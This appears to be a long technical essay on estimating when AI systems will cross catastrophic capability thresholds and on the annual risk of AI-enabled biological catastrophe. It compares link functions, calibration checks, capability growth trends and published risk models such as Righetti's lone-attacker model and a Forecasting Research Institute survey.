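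| Midpoint | Slope 0.17 | Slope 0.22 | Slope 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 170 | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.45% |
| 175 | 1.4% | 0.41% | 0.12% |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average probability is 2.1%, nearly double the central value. In the tail, a parameter error that raises the probability changes it more than an equal error in the other direction. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard should use the average, because using the best guess for each parameter understates the risk.

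Spreading the midpoint is legitimate only when it adds uncertainty that the expert's range doesn't already include. The range of 160 to 180 already reflects the expert's doubt about where the threshold lies, so spreading the midpoint for the same reason counts that doubt twice. Disagreement between experts, or a record of intervals that proved too narrow, would justify the extra spread.

A usable report for the invented example might read: "The estimated probability at 150 is about 2%, with a range of 0.1% to 7% for midpoints of 165 to 175 and slopes of 0.17 to 0.27. With the expert's original quantiles, the estimate ranges from 0.5% to 2.2% depending on whether the curve is probit, logit or complementary log-log." Reporting the two sources of uncertainty separately lets readers see whether better elicitation or a better account of the process would narrow the range. At 130, I expect most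 honest reports would give only "well below 1%, unless the curve has a floor".

Setting a minimum probability, or floor, can affect small estimates more than the choice of link function. If there is a 1% chance that the index is the wrong measure for this harm and that systems at any score can already cause it, the three common links give probabilities of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.5% at a score of 140. Without that floor, their estimates differ eightyfold. METR's 99.5% ceiling similarly allows for models that sometimes fail trivial tasks, at the top of the curve.

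### Perrier's model of crossings as tail events

Elija Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* tries to connect the probability of a crossing to the size of the damage. Its model has a randomly fluctuating parameter, α, which might represent computing resources, a system's agency or the intensity of an attack on the system's safeguards. The loss Y is zero while α is below a critical value α_c, and above that value it depends on how far the system jumps. If the fluctuations follow a logistic distribution, the probability that α exceeds α_c is given by the logistic curve, so choosing a distribution for α amounts to choosing a link function.

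Perrier's theorem concerns very large losses. It assumes an offset η(y), unrelated to the η of the link functions, such that

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

and that the offset shrinks to zero as y grows. The probability of an extreme loss would then approach the probability of crossing at all, and anyone who bounded one would have bounded the other.

The paper's example does not meet this condition. It uses a fold, a standard form from catastrophe theory, in which the new state lies at a distance proportional to the square root of α − α_c. Larger losses require α to go further past the threshold, so the offset grows with y. The probability of crossing the threshold is still an upper bound on the chance of a large loss, but it may be far higher than that chance.

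The proof instead assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large as α approaches α_c from above. If the loss were 1/(α − α_c), a loss above 100 would require α to exceed the threshold by less than 0.01. The inequality is then the wrong way round, and the probability of an extreme loss shrinks to zero as the loss grows. If every crossing caused at least some minimum loss, the probability of exceeding any loss below that minimum would equal the probability of crossing the threshold.

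Perrier also derives a power-law tail for the damage, which makes extreme losses much more common than under a normal distribution. With the fold, the damage has this tail only if α does too, so logistic fluctuations would not produce it. The paper measures neither α nor α_c in any AI system and has no data on losses. It is useful as a list of what a modeller would have to establish before treating a crossing probability as the probability of a disaster of a given size.

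### What calibration means for a rare event

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of two equally common groups, where an event has a 90% chance in one group and a 10% chance in the other. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between the groups.

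Scoring rules penalise both faults. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower scores are better. In the two-group example, the constant forecast has an average Brier score of 0.25, while a forecaster who knows which group each case belongs to averages 0.09. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the difference of 0.16 is information lost in the constant forecast, which recalibration cannot recover.

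The scores behave differently in the tail. These are the results for the invented forecasts at a score of 140.

| Link | Forecast | Brier score if crossed | Log score if crossed | Log score if not crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.006% | 1.000 | 9.7 | 0.00006 |
| Logit | 0.14% | 0.997 | 6.6 | 0.0014 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.48% | 0.990 | 5.3 | 0.0048 |

The Brier score barely separates the forecasts even after a crossing, and in a mixed set of questions a difference of 0.01 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors. The logarithmic score penalizes the probit heavily for its confidence if a crossing occurs. The probit gains so little from each non-crossing that it would need about 920 independent ones to make up for one crossing. A modeller with one catastrophic threshold will never have that many cases, so any test has to use other forecasts made by the same method.

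### Checks without a catastrophe

Modellers can get some of those forecasts from lesser thresholds that AI systems have already crossed. For example, a modeller could produce a curve from the evidence available before models matched expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, then score it against what happened. The experts who help produce the curve should not know the result, which is difficult to arrange when the result is famous. The modeller should also fix the list of thresholds in advance and include some that no system has crossed. Thresholds crossed early are more likely to be ones that turned out lower than expected, so using only crossed thresholds would make even a sound method appear to warn too late.

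Twenty such tests would provide little evidence about the tail. If each forecast correctly gave a 1% chance of a crossing, there would be no crossings 82% of the time, but there would also be none 36% of the time if the true chance were 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below the logit's 0.14% would take roughly 2,200 independent cases without a crossing.

Back-tests also assume that lesser thresholds resemble the catastrophic one. Road-safety researchers make a similar assumption when they use near-misses to study crashes. In *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that extrapolation is unreliable unless the near-misses have the same causes as crashes, because a close but controlled manoeuvre may reveal nothing about a driver's mistakes. Their results also depended on the choice of measure. On data from roundabouts,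 their method estimated that drivers turn defensive a plausible 0.8 to 1.1 seconds before a projected collision, but a more elaborate version of the measure gave values as high as 34 seconds. A method that predicts when models will pass virology exams may likewise fail for a harm that depends on laboratory skill or on an attacker's patience.

The second check counts how often stated intervals contain the true value. Out of twenty 80% intervals, about 16 should. A count of 14 is hard to interpret, because a method with true 80% coverage would get 14 or fewer 20% of the time, and one with 60% coverage would get 14 or more 25% of the time. The modeller should also record the direction of each miss, since four thresholds that all lay below their intervals are much more worrying than two below and two above. For many capabilities, the true value is known only to lie between the last system that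 failed and the first that succeeded.

Coverage cannot test the choice of link, because every curve in the first table has the same 80% interval, 160 to 180, and so would have the same coverage record. Their probabilities at 130 nevertheless range from 1 in 7 million to 1 in 39.

Refitting the model with different links is the easiest way to check whether a decision depends on the curve, and it needs no outcome data. Suppose a developer would add safeguards at any probability above 0.1%. In the invented example, all the tabulated links give a probability above 0.1% at a score of 150, but at 140 the probit alone gives one below it. Even when all the links a modeller tries lead to the same decision, the mirror-image curve, which gives 0.002% at 150, or a curve with a floor could lead to a different one. All of these curves also rise steadily with a single score, so comparing them can't show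 whether the score is measuring the wrong thing.

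## Projecting when a threshold will be crossed

The curves so far give the probability that a threshold has been crossed at a known score. To predict when AI systems will cross it, a modeller also has to forecast the score, which adds uncertainty about how the score will grow to uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

In the invented running example, the threshold has a 10% chance of lying below 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a 90% chance of lying below 180. The highest real score in September 2026 was 167, where the curve gives a 34% chance that the threshold has been crossed. If the highest score rises by 15 points in a year, it will reach 182 in September 2027, where the curve gives a 93% chance.

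### Averaging over the capability forecast

The 93% treats 15 points of growth as certain. To relax that assumption, the modeller reads the crossing probability off the curve at every possible score and weights each by how likely the score is:

P(crossed by the date) = ∫ F(x) g(x) dx

Here F is the threshold curve and g is the probability density of the score on the chosen date. In the invented example, a normal forecast centred on 182 with a standard deviation of 8 points gives an average probability of 86%. This is lower than the probability at 182 itself because the curve is flattening there. A score eight points lower reduces the probability by 23 percentage points, while a score eight points higher raises it by only five or six.

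Below the midpoint, the same uncertainty raises the estimate. A forecast centred on 158 gives a probability of 7% if the score is certain and 14% if it has a standard deviation of 8. Projecting a single growth path for systems still well below the threshold therefore understates the risk.

The calculation is equivalent to finding the probability that the score minus the threshold is positive. In the invented example, this difference has a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 11.5, which combines the standard deviations of the score (8) and the threshold (8.3). Because those two are nearly equal, learning the exact threshold would reduce the uncertainty about as much as learning next year's exact score.

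This assumes that uncertainty about how fast the index will grow is independent of uncertainty about where the threshold lies, which may not be true. If developers raise the index mainly by training on tasks that software can grade, the index may rise quickly with little gain in laboratory skill. The threshold would then be higher in the futures where the index grows fastest, so the modeller would need to forecast the two jointly.

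If capability grows steadily, the curve can also be converted into dates. At 15 points a year, the invented slope of 0.22 per point is equivalent to 3.3 log-odds per year, and the expert's range of 160 to 180 corresponds to a 16-month range, from spring 2026 to summer 2027. Moving the whole range up by ten points would delay the dates by only eight months. When capability grows this fast, people can disagree substantially about the threshold and still roughly agree about the date.

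### Growth rates of the index and of time horizons

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its December 2025 dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, gives a rate of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Epoch AI later estimated that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

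The next table applies several rates to the invented threshold, starting from 167.

| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | Score in September 2027 | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Growth stops | 167 | 34% |
| 6 | Non-reasoning models | 173 | 66% |
| 8 | Best models before April 2024 | 175 | 75% |
| 15 | Best models since April 2024 | 182 | 93% |
| 28.5 | 1.9 times the rate since April 2024 | 195.5 | 99.6% |

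The factor of 1.9 comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real gain. It also cautions that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

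The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The difference has a large effect on a forecast, because a faster pace adds extra points every year instead of just once. The modeller also has to decide which models to count. Released models matter for misuse by the public, but a developer's internal models could cross a threshold months earlier.

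METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by 7 and by 17, so starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 more than doubles the projected growth. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential trend is purely an observation, and they do not dispute the trend.

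Published intervals on these trends are too narrow for forecasting. Epoch's range of 13 to 18 points a year implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points after a year, and measurement error in a leading model's score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The combined standard deviation is 2.5 points, so most of the 8 points in the invented example reflects the chance that the trend itself will change.

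In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through Epoch's 13 record scores for reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches only about 168 by that date. On the invented curve, the new score raises the crossing probability from 34% to 71% in about two months. Epoch has also changed how it estimates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so a modeller should check that both scores come from the same edition before treating the whole difference as growth.

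### Reaching a level without crossing the threshold

Suppose investigators establish that a system at score x₀ has not crossed the threshold. The modeller then truncates the curve at x₀, as in the earlier case of a single unknown threshold. For any higher score x,

P(T ≤ x | T > x₀) = P(x₀ < T ≤ x) / P(T > x₀) = (F(x) − F(x₀)) / (1 − F(x₀))

In the invented example, clearing a system that scores 167 gives a probability of (0.933 − 0.341)/(1 − 0.341), or 90%, for a score of 182. If next year's score has a standard deviation of 8 points and cannot fall below 167, clearing the system lowers the estimate from 86% to 79%. It reduces today's probability from 34% to zero but lowers next year's much less, because the threshold, if it is above 167, most likely lies within the next 15 points.

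If the threshold has not been crossed by a score of x, the logistic curve gives a chance of kF(x) per point of crossing it in the next small step, and this chance rises with x. In the invented example, it is 7.5% per point at 167 and climbs towards 22% at higher scores. If investigators found that a system scoring 200 had not crossed the threshold, the formula would still give a 96% chance of a crossing within the next 15 points. But the invented expert gave the threshold only a 0.14% chance of lying above 200, so by then the modeller should conclude that the curve was wrong and go back to the expert.

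An absence of catastrophes is much weaker evidence than a finding that a system has not crossed. Let q be the probability that no catastrophe would have happened by now even if the system at x₀ had crossed. By Bayes' rule,

P(T ≤ x | no catastrophe) = (qF(x₀) + F(x) − F(x₀)) / (qF(x₀) + 1 − F(x₀))

This reduces to the formula for a cleared system when q is 0, and to F(x) when q is 1, because the quiet period then carries no information. These are the results for the invented threshold.

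| Chance of a quiet period despite a crossing (q) | Already crossed at 167 | Crossed at 182 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 93% |
| 1 | 34% | 93% |

For the first months after a model's release, q is probably close to 1, because an attack takes time and a failed attempt might never become public. If the safeguards hold, the absence of known attacks reflects the safeguards and is weak evidence about the model's underlying capability.

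Direct tests can lower q, though often by less than people assume. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the threshold is a doubling of the odds, the trial would have produced a null result about 64% of the time even with models that had crossed it, so q is about 0.64 for the models in the trial.

### Whether growth is already levelling off

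A forecast of steady growth will be too high if capability is about to plateau. In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth had already begun to slow. They fitted an S-shaped curve of capability over calendar time to the time horizons of 15 models in METR's data. The inflection, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve that starts near zero levels off at twice its height at the inflection, so this fit allowed for about one more doubling after that date.

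Ge and colleagues' result depended heavily on how they measured misfit. They minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR's trend uses the horizons' logarithms. On the raw scale, missing a five-hour horizon by 20% counts more than 5,000 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by 20%, so a few recent AI models determine almost the whole curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different measures make their comparison with METR unfair. They also acknowledge that they tested their statistical models, which have more parameters than METR's, only on the data used to fit them.

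Their more elaborate model multiplies a base capability component by a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Total capability can keep growing quickly after base capability slows, but it levels off once reasoning matures too, unless developers find another improvement of similar size. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026, then diverges from it.

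Measured horizons more than tripled between two later models released six months apart, when the simpler curve should have been flattening. METR's January 2026 table lists a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and METR later estimated 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's alternative fits put Opus 4.6 as low as 5 hours 20 minutes, but similar adjustments would probably shorten GPT-5's horizon as well. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

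The date of 3 July 2026 also makes the two-component model testable. The record score on Epoch's index rose from 162 in June to 174 in November. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, although Kinniment and colleagues also call them harder to measure. The plateau has not appeared so far, but five months of data on different measures cannot show whether the model is right.

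Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), puts the February paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The list also includes official forecasts that solar installation would level off and United Nations projections that the fall in birth rates would slow. He accepts that every exponential trend must end, but objects to assuming that it will end around the time of the analysis. Verhulst's population ceilings belong on the same list. Alexander chose his cases because the forecasts failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. One of his own examples, the airspeed record, did level off, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

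Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default for a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that is t years old has a probability of s/(t + s) of ending within the next s years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, t is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

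The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch's data show a change in 2024. With t = 2, the chance of another change within two years is 50%, though that change could as easily be an acceleration as a slowdown. To find the most a plateau could lower the estimate, suppose that growth in the invented example stops immediately with the probability this rule gives for a change within one year, and otherwise continues at 15 points. The crossing probability for September 2027 is then 86% with t = 7 and 74% with t = 2. A plateau lowers the probability only if it comes before the threshold, and the invented curve already gives 34% at the current score.

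Separating base from reasoning capability has predicted later data better than assuming a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests eight growth curves by fitting each to the early part of a record, measuring its errors over the next six months, then adding another observation and repeating. On the index, on the logarithm of METR's horizon and on a combined mathematics score, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

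This supports treating reasoning as a separate source of progress, but not multiplying two S-curves. None of Epoch's eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison did not directly test for a plateau. On a fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and the researchers found no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training.

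Progress may therefore slow in some kinds of work and not in others. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. A threshold that depends on judgement or physical experiments could remain distant while the index keeps rising.

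Ge and colleagues offered their forecast as a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the claim and adds a call for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts. A modeller can account for the plateau by giving it some weight in g(x) and revising that weight as new scores arrive.

### Ånestrand's dates for biological support

In *AI and Biological Risk*, Ånestrand (2025) tries to forecast when a catastrophic capability will arrive. He distinguishes basic support, which covers acquiring and deploying known biological weapons, from advanced support, which also covers the research needed to develop new ones. Either kind can go to experts or novices, which makes four thresholds.

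| Support | Developers' level he matches it to | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, for experts | None | Already passed in 2025 |
| Basic, for novices | Anthropic CBRN-3, OpenAI High | Late 2025 |
| Advanced, for experts | Anthropic CBRN-4, OpenAI Critical | Late 2026 |
| Advanced, for novices | None | Early 2028 |

He thought the first threshold had been passed, partly because OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions matched to their specialties. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected that result to come later. He based the 2028 date on his median forecast for artificial general intelligence, also 2028, because he thinks guiding novices through new research would take nearly human-level ability.

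He had little biological evidence about advanced support to experts, so he used time horizons as a proxy. He assumed that a system could give such support once it reliably completed tasks that take an expert eight hours. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's suite at the time. If that doubled every four months, it would reach about eight hours by April 2026, after two doublings. He took the 80% horizon to be a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it would need two more doublings and reach eight hours in December 2026.

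The 50% horizon passed eight hours earlier than he projected, with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the 80% horizon was no longer a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth, and for Opus 4.6 it was only a little over an hour. Reaching eight hours from there takes nearly three more doublings, which at the pace he assumed means early 2027. That is within a couple of months of his original date because his two errors almost cancel.

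Ånestrand's forecast about biology could be wrong even if his forecast of the time horizon is right. He calls time horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological capability and says it is unclear what significant support would mean. His calculation also treats eight hours as a known threshold. If the requirement could be anything from 2 to 32 hours, the range would span four doublings, which would take 16 months at his pace, or longer if progress is slower on laboratory research than on software. He gives medians without ranges, so nobody can recover a slope from his forecast.

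Developers' findings do not clearly confirm or refute the projected dates. Anthropic and OpenAI made their precautionary decisions on novice support before late 2025. But neither Hong and colleagues' trial nor Gupta and colleagues' assessment demonstrated material biological uplift, and Anthropic was still unsure about Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Ånestrand's projection of late 2025 was therefore slightly late if a precautionary decision counts as crossing the threshold, and probably too early if crossing it requires demonstrated uplift.

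The late-2026 date for experts is even harder to check. OpenAI found in September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but that finding concerned cybersecurity. Until Anthropic settles the wording of CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4, the same model could be counted as either confirming or contradicting Ånestrand's forecast.

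## Estimating the risk of biological catastrophe

Even with a reliable date for a threshold crossing, a modeller needs two more numbers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in that year: the annual risk if AI systems have not crossed the threshold, and the annual risk if they have.

### Adding a floor and a ceiling

Call these two numbers b and c. Weighting them by the crossing probability σ(k(x − m)), where σ is again the logistic function, gives

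annual risk = b + (c − b)σ(k(x − m))

The risk stays near the floor b at low scores, approaches the ceiling c at high scores, and is halfway between them at the midpoint.

The floor is above zero because people can cause epidemics without AI. The ceiling is far below 1 because crossing the threshold only makes the harm feasible. An attacker still has to gain access to a capable model, get it to help, complete months of physical work without being caught, and release something that then spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year make a serious attempt using a system over the threshold. Each has a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, and one release in five grows into an epidemic. The annual risk is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%.

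### A survey of experts and forecasters

The values of b and c have to come from judgement because they cannot be estimated from records of past catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey on the subject, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked for the same probability under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. The published comparison assumes that AI systems reached these capabilities in the first quarter of 2026.

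The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The institute says the generalists' results were similar.

The rise in the experts' estimates multiplies the odds by 5.1, which adds 1.62 to the log-odds. An ordinary logistic curve through the two points, with no ceiling below 100%, would reach a 50% annual chance of such an epidemic after only 2.6 more capability gains as large as the one between those points, but nothing in the experts' answers suggests they believed this.

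The experts' answers do not all fit a single rising curve. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus. This was slightly lower than their estimate if a model had beaten the virologists on the written test, although the practical success would be much stronger evidence of danger. The experts may have thought that a model that beats the virologists would also help skilled attackers, or they may have had trouble telling the scenarios apart.

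The survey's 0.3% is also not quite the floor. It is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes some chance that AI would reach the capability in time. If p is that chance, then

0.3% = (1 − p)b + p × 1.5%

With p at 10%, b is 0.17%, and with p at 20% it is zero. Median answers to separate questions need not satisfy this equation, so solving it for the true floor would be a mistake. A modeller running a new survey should ask each expert directly to estimate the risk if AI does not reach the capability.

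The gap between b and c may also overstate what the capability itself would add. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. An expert told to imagine this happening by early 2026 could reasonably infer that AI was advancing faster in general and would have other dangerous capabilities by 2028.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) provides a check on the floor by converting forecasts from an earlier survey into yearly rates. The forecast event is a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population. If P is the probability of the event within n years, the constant annual risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The forecasters' estimate of 0.25% by 2030 becomes 0.04% a year, and the experts' estimate of 1.22% becomes 0.18%.

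One per cent of the population is about 80 million people, 800 times the 100,000-death threshold in the 2025 survey. If both surveys' estimates were right, more than half of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million, which is hard to believe. The earlier survey had only 14 biosecurity experts, and the two panels may have disagreed, but the floor is evidently uncertain by a factor of several.

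### Safeguards and overtaken dates

In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguards were in place. Developers would keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added.

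The 0.4% estimate depends on rules that governments would have to adopt and enforce. Open models such as GLM-5.2 already score far above expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions, and a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded. For those models, only the screening half of the package is still available.

Most participants expected the test result itself to come at least five years later than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top virologists in April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

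Read literally, the survey implies an annual risk of 1.5% for 2028, because AI has met the condition. But the experts gave that number when they thought the capability was years away, and they were guessing how much practical help would come with it. They can reasonably lower their estimate if models that pass the test turn out to give novices little help in a laboratory.

### Annual risk in the running example

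The institute did not fit a logistic curve. Using its medians as a floor and a ceiling is an added assumption, and so is placing the threshold on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the invented running example, the crossing probability is 34% at a score of 167 and 93% at 182. With b at 0.3% and c at 1.5%, the annual risk is

0.3% + 1.2% × 0.34 = 0.7% at 167

0.3% + 1.2% × 0.93 = 1.4% at 182

The floor makes the choice of link function much less important. At a score of 150, the probit and logit curves both give an annual risk of 0.31%, and the complementary log-log gives 0.33%. Doubling the ceiling to 3% would raise the risk at a score of 167 from 0.7% to 1.2%, and modeling the tail of the curve more carefully would not reveal an error in the ceiling. The tail still matters for estimating how much of the risk is due to AI, because that estimate excludes the floor.

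### Righetti's model of lone attackers

A modeller can also build b and c from smaller parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model excludes states and larger groups, so he regards his result as more of a lower bound on the total biological risk.

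He multiplies six quantities. The table gives his central estimate for each, and an arrow marks any estimate he changes for a future AI system that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
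| Could also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack grows into an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in the epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The estimate of the number of people is based on the best data. Righetti counted American degrees, estimated how many degree holders could afford the equipment, and scaled the result to the world.

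He found no public experiment on laboratory success with novices, so he combined one earlier estimate by 12 experts with the 2025 survey, and used error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, as a rough check. He estimates that the share of would-be attackers still trying halves with each doubling of time, so only 8% of those who put in one month would continue for twelve. Yet by the survey's medians, people who persist for at least a year would account for 63% of the graduates' successes. To raise the success rate much, an AI system would therefore have to help those who give up after three to six months, not only the most determined people.

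The practical obstacles include getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti drew on databases of past plots, in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one. He then raised this rate because people able to do the laboratory work are probably more competent than the average plotter. His tables give graduates 26% or 33% for this step, but his text gives 50%. The summary tables also label these figures as the share caught or stopped, although he uses them as the share who succeed.

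The estimate of intent is the weakest. Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, and compared the result with rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. His 90% range is 0.03 to 3 per million PhDs a year. Public records may miss most attempts. For example, they show about one American case involving the poison ricin every three years, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

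The 20% chance of an epidemic comes largely from private conversations with experts, who disagreed about whether a suitable pathogen is already known. The estimated number of deaths is based on the history of natural epidemics.

### Where the increase from 0.15% to 1.0% comes from

Multiplying the central estimates for each group and adding the results gives an annual risk of 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti obtained by simulation. The PhDs contribute about three-quarters of this risk despite being few, because he thinks they are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and 10 times as likely to try.

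With AI coaching, the product rises to 1.1%. Righetti's simulation gives 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0%. His headline assumption is that AI raises the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, but this accounts for less than a third of the increase. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives the following results.

| Assumptions changed | Annual risk |
|---|---|
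| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises for PhDs and others | 0.68% |
| Graduates and others also become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The last change raises the product the most. Righetti reasons that more people may attempt something once they hear it has become easier. This is plausible, but no test of a model can measure the effect. The coaching on planning does not raise the product, because he assumes it roughly offsets the lower average ability of the additional people who reach that stage.

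Righetti's estimated deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, using a standard American figure of $8.75 million per life. He calls these expected deaths, but the 2,000 is the median of his simulations, and an expected value is a mean, which is much higher than the median in a distribution this skewed. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal, his 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000 imply that the means are about four times the medians, or 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year.

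He also considers a system that can help discover new pathogens. The annual risk rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the deaths rise to 52,000 because he assumes the epidemics are worse. A single ceiling cannot represent this, so a modeller could add one S-curve per threshold, each with its own midpoint and contribution to the annual risk. The modeller would then multiply each contribution by the deaths it would cause.

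Six subject experts and five generalist forecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. They had read Righetti's draft first, so they may have anchored on his numbers. Even so, some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

In the next table, each pair of estimates serves as a floor and a ceiling. The last two columns apply them to the invented running example.

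| Estimate | Floor | Ceiling | Odds ratio | Risk at 167 | Risk at 182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed experts, AI matches top virologists | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0.71% | 1.42% |
| Surveyed experts, half of non-experts can make the virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 | 0.62% | 1.19% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| Righetti, AI coaching | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7.1 | 0.46% | 0.99% |
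| Righetti's reviewers, AI coaching | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.0 | 0.27% | 0.57% |

In all the estimates, AI multiplies the odds by four to seven if there are no safeguards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Righetti used the institute's survey as an input and the institute recommended his generalist reviewers based on their answers to it. The estimates also concern different events, since the survey includes every human cause but requires ten times as many deaths.

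### Checking the ten-point assumption

Righetti assumes the ten-point rise and does not claim that any existing system causes it. His threshold would be met if, in a future randomised trial, AI raised the share of graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months by 10 percentage points.

The closest evidence is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which a slightly smaller share of novices completed the core tasks with AI models than without. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect runs from a decrease of ten percentage points to an increase of seven, so a ten-point gain lies just outside it. The trial does not test Righetti's threshold directly because it lasted less than three months, used stand-in tasks and did not require participants to have science degrees.

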